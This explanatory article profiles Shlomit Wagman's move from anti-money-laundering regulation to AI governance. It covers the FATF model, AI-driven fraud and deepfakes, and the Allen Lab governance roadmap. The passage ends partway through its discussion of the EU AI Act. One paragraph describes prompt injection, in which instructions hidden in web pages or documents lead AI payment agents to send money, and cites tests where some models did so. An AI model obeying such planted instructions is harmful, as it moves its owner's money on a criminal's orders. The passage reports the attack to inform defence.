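# Shlomit Wagman on global AI regulation and the lessons of financial-crime governance

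## Who is Shlomit Wagman, and how does the financial-crime system she worked in operate?

Shlomit Wagman is an Israeli lawyer and former financial regulator who led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority from 2016 to 2022 and now writes about AI governance as a fellow at Harvard. She wants governments to build an international system for AI modeled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and reviews how countries apply them. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, a commentary in the business magazine Fortune, Wagman (2026) argued for shared norms for states and AI companies, independent expert panels to judge compliance, and escalating consequences for those who fall short.

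Wagman's published work on AI consists only of a few short commentaries and interviews and one joint paper with the Harvard political theorist Danielle Allen and others. It merits attention largely because she spent her earlier career in the financial-crime system she now offers as a model.

### Career and affiliations

Wagman studied law and business management at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, clerked for Aharon Barak at Israel's Supreme Court and earned a doctorate from Yale Law School in 2007. After a period in private practice, she became general counsel of the Israel Money Laundering and Terror Financing Prohibition Authority (IMPA) in 2011, according to *Meet Israel's 'money sheriff' fighting money laundering, terror funding*, a Jerusalem Post interview from near the end of her time there. IMPA is Israel's financial intelligence unit, the agency that receives banks' reports of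 suspicious transactions and turns them into leads for the police and security services. Wagman was its director-general and led Israel's delegation to the FATF from 2016 to 2022, according to Harvard Kennedy School. IMPA's staff more than doubled under her, to 120.

From 2019 to 2021 she was also acting head of the Privacy Protection Authority, whose purpose is in tension with that of a financial intelligence unit. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Supreme Court adopted the authority's position on limiting the security service's monitoring of citizens.

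Biographies differ on whether Wagman was chair or co-chair of the FATF's risk working group, but co-chair is better supported. Wagman (2023) described herself as co-chair in *Combating the Networks of Illicit Finance and Terrorism*, her written testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee of 25 October that year, and Harvard's profile gives the same title. Several other biographies, including Cybertech's *Dr. Shlomit Wagman*, call her chair. The group studies how criminals and terrorists move money. It is one of five that prepare work for the plenary, the meeting of all members that makes the FATF's decisions.

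By April 2022, Wagman was a research fellow at Harvard Kennedy School's Mossavar-Rahmani Center for Business and Government and a visiting researcher at Harvard Law School's Berkman Klein Center (Harvard Kennedy School, 2022). American Banker's *Shlomit Wagman* also lists a fellowship at the Allen Lab, Danielle Allen's research group.

She has held commercial roles alongside the academic ones. FF News' *Rapyd Appoints Dr. Shlomit Wagman* announced her appointment as chief regulation and compliance officer at Rapyd, a payments company. She was a senior executive there by the time of the Senate hearing and still held the compliance post in an April 2025 interview (Wagman, 2025), but Cybertech's later biography lists it as a past job. RegTech Analyst's *Hawk strengthens AML strategy with Wagman hire* reports her appointment, apparently in 2025, as strategic adviser to Hawk, which sells AI software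 for detecting money laundering and fraud. Hawk has a direct interest in one of her recommendations, that banks adopt AI tools against financial crime. By May 2026 she had also founded a company called Integria AI.

### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The leaders of the G7 countries created the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989. Drug traffickers were moving their profits through ordinary banks, many countries had no law against it, and authorities lost track of the money once it crossed a border. The United Nations had estimated worldwide drug proceeds at $300 billion in 1987. The FATF's thirtieth-anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), lists sixteen founding members. Wagman's Fortune article associates the FATF with the G20, which has endorsed its standards but did not found it.

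The FATF's legal basis was thin from the start. According to the legal commentary *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)*, it was founded by a very short paragraph in the summit's economic declaration and remained a temporary body for three decades, with members repeatedly renewing its non-binding mandate. Ministers made the mandate open-ended in April 2019. The Austrian Finance Ministry's *Financial Action Task Force* lists 40 members today, and nine regional bodies modelled on the FATF extend its standards to more than 200 jurisdictions. The Paris secretariat had about 50 staff in 2019, so officials lent by member governments do most of the work.

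The standards date from 1990, when the FATF agreed on 40 Recommendations covering criminal law, bank regulation and cooperation between countries. It added terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012, and cryptocurrency in 2018. The Recommendations are not a treaty, but Wagman calls them "mandatory", and in practice governments largely treat them that way because of the reviews and lists described below. The UN Security Council made one part of them legally binding in March 2019, when Resolution 2462 required every state to make terrorist financing a crime, even where the money has no link to a particular attack.

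A Recommendation has no effect on a bank until a country writes it into national law. The resulting anti-money-laundering (AML) rules oblige banks and certain other firms to detect, report and block criminal money. A bank must first run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a client is and, if the client is a company, which person ultimately owns it. It must then monitor the account, keep records and report anything suspicious to the national financial intelligence unit. Money laundering disguises the criminal origin of funds so that their owner can spend them openly. As Wagman explained to The Jerusalem Post, terrorist financing often starts with legitimate money, sometimes from donors who believe they are helping orphans, and uses it to pay for violence, so investigators look at the destination more than the source.

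One of her cases shows how the chain works. An Israeli bank turned down a client's proposed investment but reported the attempt, as the law required. An analyst at IMPA noticed handwriting on a page of the attached contract, entered it into the agency's system and found that the writer was a close relative of the head of a major criminal organisation. When a different bank later approved a deal, the relative's name no longer appeared in the papers. All earlier attempts to reach the organisation's funds had failed.

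The FATF checks countries through mutual evaluation, a review of one country's laws and results by experts from other countries. France, Sweden and the United Kingdom volunteered for the first reviews in 1991. By the third round, in the 2000s, most countries had the required laws, yet reviewers kept finding that little came of them. Some supervisors, for instance, never checked whether banks were identifying the owners of companies. Since 2013 the evaluators have therefore given two separate sets of marks:

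- For technical compliance, they rate the laws on the books against each of the 40 Recommendations, from compliant through largely and partially compliant to non-compliant.
- For effectiveness, they rate results against 11 "immediate outcomes", such as the use of financial intelligence or the confiscation of criminal assets, as high, substantial, moderate or low.

The gap between the two can be wide. None of the countries assessed by spring 2019 had earned a high mark for preventing the misuse of companies and trusts, and 44 per cent had earned a low one. The FATF itself concluded that the laws existed but the authorities were not using them.

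All members of the wider network may comment on a draft report before the plenary adopts it. Afterwards the country reports back on its progress, and the FATF can raise or lower its marks. A new round of evaluations is now under way. In June 2026, the FATF announced that it had adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye (FATF, 2026).

The plenary keeps two public lists of countries with serious failings. Countries on the grey list are under increased monitoring, which means they have committed to fix "strategic deficiencies" within agreed timeframes, according to the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). The black list names high-risk countries, and the FATF asks other governments to act against them. In October 2026 the FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list. It did not change the black list, which consists of Iran,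 North Korea and Myanmar. It asks governments to impose countermeasures on Iran and North Korea, but only to check business with Myanmar more closely. Vietnam stayed on the grey list with a warning that the FATF will consider next steps unless the country makes tangible improvements by the next plenary, according to *International cooperation*, a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA.

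The FATF cannot fine anyone, and a listing costs a country money only because banks elsewhere respond to it. National authorities pass the lists on. The US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, for example, told American institutions to consider the October changes when reviewing their obligations and policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which is based on the unit's notice. A bank dealing with a high-risk country has to ask more questions and file more reports. Israel's 2021 rules for cryptocurrency and other digital finance firms, for instance, require reports on certain transactions above 50,000 shekels, but the threshold drops to 5,000 where a country counts as high-risk for terrorist financing. Each payment becomes more expensive to process, and some banks stop taking the business.

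Wagman told the Senate that grey-listing limits a country's financial sector in the global market and that blacklisting "dramatically" cuts its dealings with foreign institutions, though she gave no figures. The pressure can also harm people it isn't meant to target. The FATF warns against "de-risking", in which banks drop whole regions or classes of customers to avoid assessing them. This leaves charities without accounts and pushes others towards unregulated channels.

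### Israel's evaluation and admission

Israel went through this process during Wagman's term. She has described the country as moving from the blacklist to very high effectiveness. It became an observer at the FATF in February 2016, but full membership required a successful mutual evaluation (FATF, 2018). The evaluators visited from 6 to 22 March 2018. Wagman says there were ten of them and that they interviewed officials from across the Israeli economy, as well as from the Shin Bet and the Mossad, the domestic and foreign intelligence services. The plenary adopted their report in October, and on 10 December 2018 the FATF published it and admitted Israel as a full member.

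The effectiveness marks, from the executive summary of the FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in Israel* (2018), were these:

| Mark | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| High | Use of financial intelligence; confiscation; investigation and prosecution of terrorist financing |
| Substantial | Understanding of risk and national coordination; international cooperation; transparency of companies and trusts; investigation and prosecution of money laundering; preventing terrorists from raising and moving funds |
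| Moderate | Supervision of firms; preventive measures by firms; sanctions against the financing of weapons of mass destruction |
| Low | None |

IMPA was largely responsible for the first of the high marks. The evaluators praised its database, its trained analysts and its close work with the police and security services. Between 2014 and 2017 Israel averaged 415 money-laundering investigations and 34 convictions a year, though nearly four in five prosecutions were of people accused of laundering the proceeds of their own crimes rather than professional launderers working for others.

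Israel did worst at making private firms help prevent financial crime. Estate agents, dealers in precious metals and firms that set up companies and trusts were not covered by the rules at all. Lawyers and accountants had no duty to report suspicious transactions. Financial supervisors had imposed few penalties on firms that broke the rules, and the evaluators called for "major improvements" in supervision and in the firms' own controls. For technical compliance, they rated Israel compliant with 17 Recommendations, largely compliant with 17 and partially compliant with five; one did not apply.

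Later changes were modest. The FATF's *Israel* shows that, after a 2022 follow-up report, the country was rated compliant with 16 Recommendations, largely compliant with 19 and partially compliant with four. Its rating had risen for wire transfers and fallen for new technologies. Three of the four partially compliant ratings concern businesses and professions outside finance, the same gap as in 2018. The effectiveness ratings are still the original ones.

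Wagman's biographies describe the result in stronger terms than these documents do. Her Harvard profile places Israel "among the top three most effective countries in the world", and Israel Hayom's *Israel joins watchdog group combating terror financing, money laundering* (2018) attributed a similar phrase to the FATF. Neither the FATF's announcement nor the executive summary contains such a ranking. Three high marks out of eleven were a strong result, and her Senate testimony describes it more exactly, citing those three marks and calling them rare. The profile also credits IMPA's work under her with the seizure of "billions of illicit funds". The evaluators put completed confiscations at an average of €24.6 million a year from 2013 to 2017. The figures could both be right, since authorities may seize far more than courts finally confiscate and the profile names no currency, but of the two,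 outside reviewers examined only the confiscation figure.

### The claim about ISIS financing

The headline of Wagman's 2026 article credits her with helping to design the system that "brought down" the finances of ISIS, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014. In the article itself, she writes more modestly of "leading international coordination against ISIS financing". Fortune's *Shlomit Wagman*, the magazine's page of her articles, lists the piece under a title that doesn't mention ISIS. In an earlier interview, Calcalist's *Gaza would look like Dubai*, she said that a global coalition had followed the group's money and that she had chaired one of the international working groups involved. That role is plausible for a co-chair of the FATF's risk group, but much smaller than the headline suggests.

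The FATF did run a campaign in those years. In 2015 it checked whether nearly 200 jurisdictions had laws that criminalized terrorist financing and let the authorities freeze terrorists' assets, and 96 countries then passed new legislation. After the Paris attacks that November, it called a special meeting and stepped up the work. The campaign was already under way when Wagman took over the Israeli delegation. The FATF measures the campaign's success by the laws passed and cites individual cases, such as Sweden's conviction in March 2019 of four people who had sent money to ISIS. Neither the FATF nor Wagman estimates how much income ISIS lost as a result.

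The war against ISIS is also an obvious rival explanation. ISIS raised most of its money inside the territory it held, from oil, taxes and extortion. A US-led coalition and local forces bombed its oil installations and had retaken that territory by 2019, which would have eliminated most of its income whatever banks abroad did. Financial controls could make it harder for the group to sell oil, receive donations or move its reserves, but Wagman does not try to separate their effect from that of the war. The controls also did not keep terrorists in general out of the financial system. The FATF's *Methods and Trends* introduces a July 2025 study of terrorist financing by warning of terrorists' "persistent ability" to exploit that system.

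## What harm from AI does Wagman warn about, and what does she want done?

Wagman's main warning is that AI lets criminals and hostile states deceive people and attack systems faster and more cheaply than banks and governments can respond. In *Weaponized AI*, an undated commentary for Harvard's Ash Center, she describes four threats:

- Psychological warfare and misinformation. A fake video of a head of state making inflammatory remarks could push countries towards war before anyone had checked it.
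- Election interference. Fabricated scandals and altered public records could mislead voters and make them distrust legitimate institutions.
- Cybercrime and financial fraud. Criminals use AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, to write scams tailored to each victim. They also use deepfakes, synthetic audio, video or images that imitate a real person, to get past identity checks.
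- Attacks on critical infrastructure. AI can find and exploit weaknesses in power grids, satellites and military communications at speeds no human attacker could match. Wagman includes nuclear and biological weapons here, and writes that AI allows terrorist groups to build unconventional weapons "with minimal resources".

Her evidence for these harms is uneven. Her examples about war and elections are hypothetical. The commentary offers no support for her claim about weapons, which is probably too strong, since a group with good instructions from an AI model still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Fraud, the subject she knows professionally, is the only harm for which she cites a tool that criminals have used (FraudGPT, which produces copies of banking websites in seconds) and an actual theft.

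### Why bank safeguards miss the fraud

Wagman developed the argument about fraud in Fortune on 22 April 2026. Earlier that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jay Powell had called in the heads of leading American banks to discuss Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In *The Mythos meeting focused on the wrong AI risk to banks*, Wagman (2026) agreed that the danger was real but thought the officials had defined it too narrowly.

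Wagman first warns that AI makes targeted fraud easier. A fraudster used to spend time learning about a victim and keeping up a believable conversation. AI can produce thousands of messages, voices and videos in seconds, each adapted to its target. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* of April 2025, she gave the example of an agent that collects details from LinkedIn and uses them to create a personalised phishing campaign at almost no cost. A friend of hers had fallen for a fake invitation to speak at a conference.

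The criminal then poses as an executive, an adviser or a relative, creates a sense of urgency and persuades the victim to send money. As Wagman puts it, customers "are not necessarily hacked. They are convinced." At this point most of the bank's safeguards stop being useful. Passwords, security codes and fingerprints establish that the account holder is giving the instruction, which is true in this kind of fraud. Monitoring rules are designed to detect the habits of human fraudsters, not networks of AI agents working at machine speed.

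Rabihah Butler made a similar observation for Thomson Reuters, which sells its own fraud-detection tools. In *AI-powered fraud* (2026), Butler wrote that the biggest losses often happen in correctly authenticated sessions.

Wagman also warns that deepfakes can defeat biometric checks and banks' know-your-customer checks. She treats this as part of the same problem, but it needs a different defence. Better identity checks can stop someone impersonating a customer, but they don't protect a real customer who has been deceived.

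The theft she mentions in *Weaponized AI* is the latter kind. A fake chief financial officer on a video call told an employee to transfer $25 million, and the employee did. She doesn't name the company, but the description matches the fraud against the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong in early 2024, in which the employee's apparent colleagues on the call were also fake. The employee was authorized to make payments, so checking the employee's identity would have revealed nothing wrong.

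US prosecutors made similar allegations in November 2026, accusing an international network of using AI-generated voices and faces to impersonate executives and lawyers and trick employees into transferring money, according to Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*. The alleged fraud comes to $129 million, and The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme* lists three defendants. An Israeli case from June fits her warning about identity checks. Police arrested a 20-year-old on suspicion of using AI agents to impersonate dozens of people and open bank accounts in their names, according to Israel National News' *20-year-old man suspected of stealing dozens of identities using AI agents* (2026).

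The Fortune headline makes a stronger claim than the article. It calls the Mythos risk the "wrong" one and fraud the one "nobody is talking about", whereas Wagman writes that fraud is a parallel threat that deserves similar attention, "not a greater threat than cyber risk". Many people were also already discussing fraud. A month earlier, INTERPOL and the UN's drugs and crime office held a Global Fraud Summit in Vienna with delegates from more than 124 countries, according to the Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna*.

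### How much of the loss comes from AI?

Wagman writes, without giving a source, that AI-enabled fraud is heading for "trillions of dollars in losses in the coming years". INTERPOL's threat assessment of March 2026 put worldwide losses from financial fraud at $442 billion in 2025, but called this "one estimate" and warned of significant under-reporting, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*. At that rate, losses from all fraud would reach $1 trillion in a little over two years and $2 trillion in four and a half. "Trillions" is therefore a reasonable forecast for all fraud, but a much bolder one for fraud that depends on AI.

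Of these agencies, only the FBI gives a dollar figure for fraud losses linked to AI. It first did so in its report on 2025 complaints, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The losses in the table come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), and the percentages are calculated from them. Business email compromise is the FBI's term for frauds in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment.

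| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses linked to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

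The AI figures are almost certainly too low, because they depend on victims mentioning AI, and a victim fooled by a good deepfake may never know it was one. The alleged $129 million scheme alone is more than four times the AI-linked business email losses for all of 2025, although it may have run for longer and had victims outside the United States. But nobody knows how large the undercount is. The gap between AI-linked and total investment losses could exist because most of those scams didn't use AI, though the FBI takes it as proof that many victims don't realise AI was involved. Even if AI's true share of reported losses were five times the recorded share, nearly four-fifths of those losses would not involve AI.

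Her view that AI makes fraud more profitable has better support. INTERPOL (2026) reported that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, though it did not explain the calculation in its announcement. In the FBI's data, the average AI-linked complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Part of the difference arises because many AI-linked losses come from investment fraud, which causes large losses even without AI. For business email compromise, the average loss was about $224,000 in AI-linked complaints and $123,000 in all complaints. But only 135 complaints in that category mentioned AI, and companies that lose more may investigate more thoroughly and so be more likely to discover that AI was used.

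The FBI's figures also support her view that fraud deserves about as much attention as cyber risk gets. The FBI attributed 85 per cent of all losses in 2025 to online fraud and only $32 million to ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's computers until someone pays. The ransomware figure leaves out lost business and repairs, so the real gap is smaller.

Her claim that fraud has gone from manual to "machine-driven" is premature. INTERPOL found that scam centres involve hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficked and forced to commit online fraud. Criminal groups would have little reason to hold so many workers if software had already replaced them. The FBI's figures also don't look much like the steady "leakage" across millions of transactions that she describes. Investment fraud made up 7 per cent of complaints but 41 per cent of losses, with an average loss of nearly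 $119,000.

The trend points the way she expects. Losses reported to the FBI rose 26 per cent in 2025. Consumer losses reported to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rose 25 per cent in 2024, to $12.5 billion, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Gulf News' *Financial frauds cost global economy over $442 billion in 2025* reports that INTERPOL expects fraud to grow significantly over the next three to five years, mainly because AI is becoming easier to obtain.

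### AI agents that pay and trade

Wagman is more hopeful about agents that customers will use themselves. In the 2025 interview, she predicted that agents would soon order a pizza from a car, buy concert tickets the moment they went on sale and buy shares at a target price, without a person approving each payment. They would also compare loans and choose the cheapest way to transfer money. For payments between countries, she suggested stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose value follows that of an ordinary currency. A program would release the money once preset conditions were met. She said the industry would first need consumer protection and safeguards against money laundering.

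By February 2026 her list of dangers was longer. The abstract for her Harvard seminar, *Synthetic Agents, Real Money* (2026), includes AI-generated fraud, loss of privacy, biased recommendations, market manipulation and the concentration of economic power in platforms that hold the most data. Cybertech lists her book of the same title as forthcoming, but it does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

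In 2025 Wagman urged financial firms to fight fraud by investing in technology that distinguishes machines from humans. AI agents that pay on customers' behalf would complicate that advice. Detecting a machine is a useful warning sign while customers make their own payments, but a much weaker one once honest customers have software pay for them. Banks would then need to know whose agent it was and what the owner had allowed it to do. Her seminar abstract mentions new protocols for agent identity, which could meet the first need.

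A criminal can also deceive the agent instead of its owner. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Researchers at the security company Zscaler got four of 26 AI models to make payments this way in controlled tests, according to *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it*, a blog post by the fraud-prevention firm Callsign.

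The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 partly fits Wagman's account. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported that month, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. The interviews are social engineering of the kind she warns about. But the attackers broke into a company's systems rather than tricking a customer into approving a payment, so the theft is closer to the cyber risk behind the Mythos meeting. The months of work on one target also differ from low-effort deception of many people. The security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacking of the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI, as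 The Jerusalem Post reported in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026).

### Her remedies

Besides recommending an international standard-setter for AI, Wagman wants banks to look for fraud while a payment is in progress and be able to stop the payment even when the customer has authorised it. To do this, she says, they should combine their data on fraud, money laundering and customer behaviour, which many keep in separate systems. They should also share warning signs with other banks, using technology that protects customers' privacy. She calls the use of AI against AI-driven fraud "Defence AI" and wants humans to oversee it.

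Wagman wants governments to offer incentives for AI safety tools, including deepfake detection, which she considers underfunded, and to educate the public about deception. She would require some developers of high-risk AI applications to assess the risks and test how their systems hold up under attack. She also wants regulators to call in bank chiefs about fraud, as they did about Mythos.

Much of the advice to banks describes the products of Hawk, the company she advises. FinTech Global's *Hawk appoints Dr Shlomit Wagman as strategic advisor* (2026) was published on 17 February, two months before the Fortune article. The Fortune article's biographical note lists her Harvard fellowship and former public posts but not Hawk. By contrast, The Innovator identified her as a Rapyd executive in its 2025 interview, where she used Rapyd's AI checks on new clients as an example. In one case, the software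 detected that the ID numbers on a customer's documents did not match.

People with no product to sell also support parts of the programme. The Wilson Center's account of the Vienna summit reports a consensus for better information sharing and cooperation between public bodies and companies. A deceived customer's bank may see one unusual payment, while the receiving bank sees an account collecting similar payments from strangers. Each has only part of the evidence, so a warning from one to the other could stop the transfer. INTERPOL already runs an international stop-payment mechanism, I-GRIP.

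The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a bank handles ten million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its software catches 90 per cent of the frauds but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest payments. It would stop 900 frauds and about 100,000 honest payments. Real systems may do better, but Wagman gives no error rates. She mentions "friction" only as a result of failing to act, although her own remedy would cause some. Sharing warnings could also spread one bank's mistake about a customer to every other bank. She says privacy-preserving technology can keep sensitive data from being exposed, but she doesn't name a method or explain how a customer would correct a false warning.

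In 2025 Wagman said that when AI goes wrong in a financial firm, "it goes wrong across all services at scale", and that firms would need more skilled staff to check it. Those staff can review a sample of decisions and handle appeals, but they can't examine every payment that software must judge in seconds.

Better monitoring at banks would also miss part of the problem. About $659 million of the $893 million in AI-linked losses that the FBI recorded involved cryptocurrency. A bank may see only a customer buying cryptocurrency, which is often legitimate, before the money moves beyond its control. Police work can help with some of these frauds. The FBI credits its Operation Level Up, which targets cryptocurrency investment scams, with reducing potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024.

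Public education is cheap, but knowing about fraud does not necessarily prepare people for it. CFP Board's *Protecting Older Americans from the New Face of Fraud* (2026) describes a widening gap between people's awareness of fraud and their preparedness for it, though the board certifies financial planners and recommends their services as part of the solution. Wagman says AI detects deepfakes better than people do. If she is right, teaching people to spot a fake voice will help less than teaching them to hang up and call back on a number they already know.

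In her Fortune article, Wagman doesn't discuss who should bear the losses from fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse victims of authorised-payment fraud up to £85,000, according to Callsign. Such a rule gives banks a financial reason to prevent fraud and lets them choose the tools, but it may also encourage them to delay or refuse legitimate payments more often.

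## What does the Allen Lab roadmap propose, and how does it compare AI rules in Europe, the United States and China?

The Allen Lab roadmap, *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2024), is a paper Wagman wrote with Danielle Allen, Hubbard and others. They argue that governments should not only limit the damage from AI but also decide what they want the technology to achieve and spend public money to achieve it.

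Wagman was one of six authors of that version, a preprint from January 2024. Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) published the paper in the journal AI and Ethics with a seventh author, Omoaholo Omoakhalen. The abstract of *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025) mentions 17 recommendations, one more than the preprint lists, and gives a larger role to "power-sharing liberalism", Allen's political philosophy. The journal version keeps the preprint's six tasks for government.

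All six authors contributed equally, according to the preprint, so its views belong to the group. Wagman probably shaped the passages on fraud and money laundering, judging by her professional background. Microsoft and the accounting firm EY helped fund the research network behind the paper, though the paper's proposals would mean more regulation for companies like Microsoft.

### Power-sharing liberalism

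Allen set out the philosophy in her 2023 book *Justice by Means of Democracy*. Allen and colleagues apply it to technology in four propositions:

1. Technology ought to advance human flourishing.
2. Flourishing requires individual autonomy. This includes negative liberties, such as freedom from interference with one's property or speech, and positive liberties, which means governing one's own life and sharing in the government of one's society.
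3. Autonomy requires democratic values, because people live under shared rules and don't govern themselves unless they help to make those rules.
4. Autonomy requires "the material bases of empowerment". The authors want an economy in which people have productive work and some power over it, as well as an income.

They complain that most existing AI rules protect only negative liberties. A privacy law can protect someone from a particular system, but it doesn't determine whether a government should encourage AI that replaces workers or AI that helps them do more. In the fourth proposition, they favour the second kind.

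The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin welcomed this wider view in a published response, but said the paper's principles can be as "vague and elusive" as those it criticises. The complaint is fair, because a government could accept all four propositions and still not know whether to approve a tutoring program that raises test scores but leaves pupils dependent on it. The authors also concede that the case for positive liberties is "problematic" for non-democratic societies, so the philosophy could hardly serve as common ground with China.

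Their distinction between capability risk and interaction risk is more practical. A capability risk comes from what the AI system does. If developers train a bail algorithm on racially biased data, for example, its decisions will reinforce the bias. An interaction risk comes from how the system affects the people and institutions around it. Judges may let the algorithm make so many of their decisions that the public stops seeing the courts as legitimate.

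The two risks need different remedies. Better training data could reduce the bias, but it wouldn't reduce judges' dependence on the tool and might increase it, since they would have more reason to defer to an accurate tool. The authors therefore want AI regulators to work with specialists in fields such as health, labour and education, who may find that the best remedy isn't to restrict the technology.

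### The six tasks

Allen and colleagues divide the work of governing AI into six tasks:

| Task | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Block and reduce harm | Look beyond harm to individuals to effects on health, democracy and the economy; give existing agencies more technical staff; create an AI regulator to coordinate them |
| See and control new capabilities | Oversee frontier laboratories; build publicly owned computing power |
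| Block bad actors | Make AI systems easier to audit; share information between countries; test security; limit synthetic content |
| Steer towards public goods | Fund research that markets neglect, and give opportunities as much attention as harms |
| Build human capital | Encourage technical graduates to spend part of their careers in public service; put people trained in ethics on government AI teams |
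| Strengthen democratic control | Adopt ranked-choice or approval voting and non-partisan primaries; build digital tools for public participation |

Existing agencies would be mainly responsible for addressing everyday harms by enforcing consumer, labour and anti-discrimination law. For low-risk products, the authors suggest an industry-supported certification board. Developers would declare their own products low-risk, and the AI regulator would audit the board's catalogue.

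The voting reforms are the furthest from ordinary AI policy. The authors reason that moving power from companies to public agencies helps only if the public controls the agencies. They also think ranked-choice voting might reduce the incentive to flood a campaign with AI-generated attacks. They offer little evidence for that effect, and they ask political scientists to keep studying the reforms they recommend adopting.

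The roadmap proposes that AI companies try experiments such as putting members of the public on boards or consulting citizens' assemblies. These ideas respond to the trouble at OpenAI, where a non-profit board had to serve both a public mission and private investors. The roadmap also calls for international bodies, including one modelled on the FATF.

### Licensing frontier laboratories

The roadmap's strictest domestic proposal concerns developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Allen and colleagues wanted to require a licence for laboratories researching models expected to have new capabilities. This went further than President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies with a certain amount of computing power to register with the US Commerce Department.

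A licensed laboratory would have to meet security standards and evaluate its models continuously during training and after release. A model with new capabilities would also have to satisfy the regulator's criteria before release. The Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security would run their own tests so that the government didn't have to rely on the companies' results. This would require a lot of computing power and, the authors acknowledge, a significant investment of public funds.

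A licence has one clear advantage over rules for finished products: it applies while a laboratory is still developing the model. Deciding who needs a licence is difficult because a regulator can measure computing power but can only forecast whether a model will have new capabilities. The laboratory is in the best position to make that forecast, but it has a reason to understate those capabilities.

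The proposal is also unfinished. The authors don't explain when the regulator could refuse or withdraw a licence. In their key recommendations, they leave out licensing and ask only for "oversight", including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or act dangerously. They call for a free-standing regulator in one passage and give the role to the Commerce Department in another.

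### Blocking bad actors

This part of the paper is the closest to Wagman's later commentaries, which also warn about deepfakes and AI-assisted attacks on software and critical infrastructure.

The roadmap adds a danger that Wagman's articles on fraud don't develop. Criminals could use AI to find gaps between countries' financial rules and plan how to launder money through them. Launderers already do this with help from lawyers and accountants. AI could make the same expertise cheaper, although the roadmap doesn't cite a case in which it has.

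The roadmap's technical remedies include watermarks that mark synthetic content and tools that track where a video or image came from. These can help an honest platform or news organisation, but a fraudster can use software that adds no watermark. Audits are also limited, because a company can monitor how customers use a model on its own servers, but not how people use a model they have downloaded and run privately.

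The authors are inconsistent about such open models. When they discuss bad actors, they describe the issue as unsettled and cite a joint statement, released by Mozilla, whose signatories argue that openness improves safety. Later they call for a global commitment to "no unregulated release to open source".

### Can agencies settle the dispute over existential risk?

AI policy has long been divided between people who focus on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry that future AI could cause human extinction. Allen and colleagues call this "an organizational problem" rather than a philosophical one. They argue that existing agencies can deal with present harms while a new agency or task force watches for dangerous capabilities.

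They are right that a government can do both. A civil-rights office that investigates hiring software doesn't stop another office from testing whether a model can help build a weapon. But the two offices would compete for money, computing power and AI specialists, and the authors write that government needs many more specialists. If a legislature pays for 100, someone has to decide how many will test frontier models and how many will audit welfare algorithms.

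That decision depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much weight to give it, which the two camps disagree about. The authors write that people who predict extreme risks have "taken cues from science fiction" and tend to prioritise unlikely catastrophes. A government that agreed would presumably give the new agency a much smaller budget than one that thought catastrophe likely.

Some decisions also affect both kinds of risk. Releasing a model openly lets outside researchers look for bias and makes users less dependent on a few companies, but it also lets criminals remove the safeguards. Licensing might prevent a disaster, but it might also protect large laboratories from competitors, and the paper counts the growing power of technology executives as a harm to democracy. The paper gives the coordinating body no rule for making these choices.

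Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, treat such choices as unavoidable. They built a tool that scores how strongly an AI policy emphasises each of five goals: safety, national security, civil rights, competition and industrial policy. They leave the weighting to the user because they consider policymaking "a political act". On that view, assigning tasks to agencies is a sensible way to carry out a decision about priorities, but policymakers still have to make that decision.

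### The European Union

The roadmap's comparison of national rules is the group's work, and Wagman does not appear to have published one of her own. The group found that countries were mostly extending their existing political traditions to AI. Besides the three large powers, the roadmap describes Japan, which preferred principles to binding rules, and the United Kingdom, which left AI to its existing regulators.

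Allen and colleagues describe the EU's AI Act as a law that sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring by governments, and sets requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. It leaves most others largely alone. The authors call the list of high-risk uses "impressive and comprehensive" but make three criticisms:

- The law often overlooks harm from making AI, including poor labour conditions and damage to the climate.
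- It fails to ban some highly dangerous uses, such as facial recognition systems linked to human rights abuses.
- It has no strategy for new harms that might appear as AI becomes more powerful.

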